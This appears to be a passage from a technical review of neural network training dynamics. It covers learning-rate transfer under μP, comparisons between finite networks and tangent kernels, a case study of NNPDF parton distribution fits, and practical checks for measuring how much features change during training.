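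Learning rates transfer less reliably across changes other than width. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best peak rate carried over across widths, but longer runs favoured smaller rates. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a 12-layer network on small images, reused the rate on ImageNet, and concluded that μP transfers well across width at the same depth but poorly to a much deeper model. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that findings on depth conflict in the literature, and that an alternative scaling from 2024 does no worse than μP in practice. Transfer can also fail across network size, as in the clear instability that *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports for large networks in particle physics.

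### Finite networks against the kernels

Lee and colleagues found close agreement between finite networks and their linearisations in several settings, including a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images, and a convolutional network with skip connections and 1,024 channels, trained on the full dataset. A finite network's own tangent kernel at initialisation predicted training better than the infinite-width kernel did. This makes sense because the finite network's kernel differs from the limit by order 1/√N at initialisation but changes by only about 1/N during training.

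These networks were very wide and trained at small learning rates. The gap between the network and its linearisation grew with the size of the training set, so larger datasets need wider networks to keep the gap small. With cross-entropy loss, the gap could become much larger late in training because some outputs keep growing.

A kernel that agrees with a trained network does not necessarily give the best predictions. In CIFAR-10 tests by Novak and colleagues, fully connected networks did worse than their corresponding kernel, but flattened convolutional networks did better than theirs when trained with ReLU and a large learning rate. This result is consistent with large steps taking the network out of the kernel regime, although the researchers did not measure how much the features changed.

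Tasks that reuse what a network has learned provide the most direct evidence that feature learning helps. Pretraining is useless for these tasks in the kernel limit, because the hidden features stay as they were at random initialisation. Yang and Hu calculated the infinite-width μP limit for Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from text, and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples each. On both tasks, the μP limit outperformed the tangent kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened.

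Helias and colleagues also regard feature learning as central to why trained networks outperform the Gaussian process and need fewer examples. But the CIFAR-10 results for fully connected networks show that training the features does not always beat a fixed kernel. Comparing a finite network with an infinite one also changes several things at once. A cleaner test would keep the architecture, width and data fixed and vary only how much the features can change during training.

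### A case from particle physics

Physicists use parton distribution functions to describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The NNPDF collaboration fits them with an ensemble of small tanh networks, each with two inputs, hidden layers of 25 and 20 neurons, and eight outputs. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on a differently perturbed copy of the data. The spread of the results measures the fit's uncertainty, so it matters how much of that spread comes from the initial state.

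In *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025) followed such an ensemble from initialisation to the end of training. To simplify the problem, they fitted one combination of the functions to synthetic data generated from a known answer, using plain gradient descent. Before training, the kernel recursion closely matched the covariance of 1,000 random networks, even with layers this narrow.

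The tangent kernel changed substantially for about the first 20,000 of 50,000 epochs and then settled. At the start, only a few of its eigenvalues were large enough to matter. During those first 20,000 or so epochs, the third, fourth and fifth eigenvalues grew by one or two orders of magnitude, and the loss dropped sharply at the same time. Noise in the data barely changed this pattern. The kernel of a larger network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, took longer to settle, so extra width at these sizes did not simply bring the network closer to constant-kernel training.

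Once the kernel has settled, training again has an exact solution:

$$f_t = U(t)\,f_0 + V(t)\,Y .$$

Here f₀ is the function when the kernel is frozen, Y is the data, and the matrices U and V depend on the frozen kernel and on how the measurements relate to the function. Chiefa and colleagues compared this formula with the fully trained networks. It matched them well if they froze the kernel near the point where it settled, and less well for earlier kernels. They also applied the formula to new random functions. Kernels from early in training failed to bring these functions close to the true answer. Later kernels brought them close faster than ordinary training does, because those kernels had already adapted to the data.

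The kernel at initialisation therefore could not predict the result, but part of the initial function f₀ survived to the end. Components of f₀ along eigenvectors with zero eigenvalue never change once the kernel has settled, and other components fade at different rates. At momentum fractions x above roughly 0.01, where there were data, the uncertainty from the data came to dominate. At smaller x, the outcome depended on the form of the input. When the networks took both x and log x as inputs, they varied much more in this region at initialisation, and this variation still dominated the uncertainty after long training, so the error bars there largely reflect the choice of network and initialisation.

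### Practical checks

To measure how much training changes the kernel, one can compute Θ on a few hundred inputs before and after training and divide the norm of the difference by the norm of the original matrix. Comparing only successive steps can miss a large total change, because many small changes can add up. It also helps to track the largest eigenvalues, because rescaling Θ changes only the speed of learning, while a change in the eigenvalues' ratios or in the eigenvectors alters what the network learns first.

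**Weight movement.** One test is to measure the relative change in each weight matrix and in the hidden activations on a fixed set of inputs. Measuring at several widths is more informative than measuring at one. For networks with at least two hidden layers, the scalings above predict the following:

| Relative change during training | Tangent-kernel scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output weights | falls as 1/√N | stays constant |
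| Weights between hidden layers | falls as 1/N | falls as 1/√N |
| Hidden activations | falls as 1/√N | stays constant |

Features can change during training even when the weights change very little. At a width of 10,000, the matrices between hidden layers change by only about 1% under μP, but the activations change by order 1 because the updates align with each layer's inputs.

One way to check the kernel prediction is to linearise the network around its starting weights and train the linear model on the same data, with the same loss, learning rate and number of steps. The two models' outputs are then compared on individual test examples, since two models can reach the same accuracy with different errors. If the outputs agree across several random seeds, the initial state and the data are enough to predict the outcome. If they disagree, one can fit a new output layer to the trained hidden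 features and another to the original random ones. The difference in test accuracy shows whether the change in the features was useful for the task.
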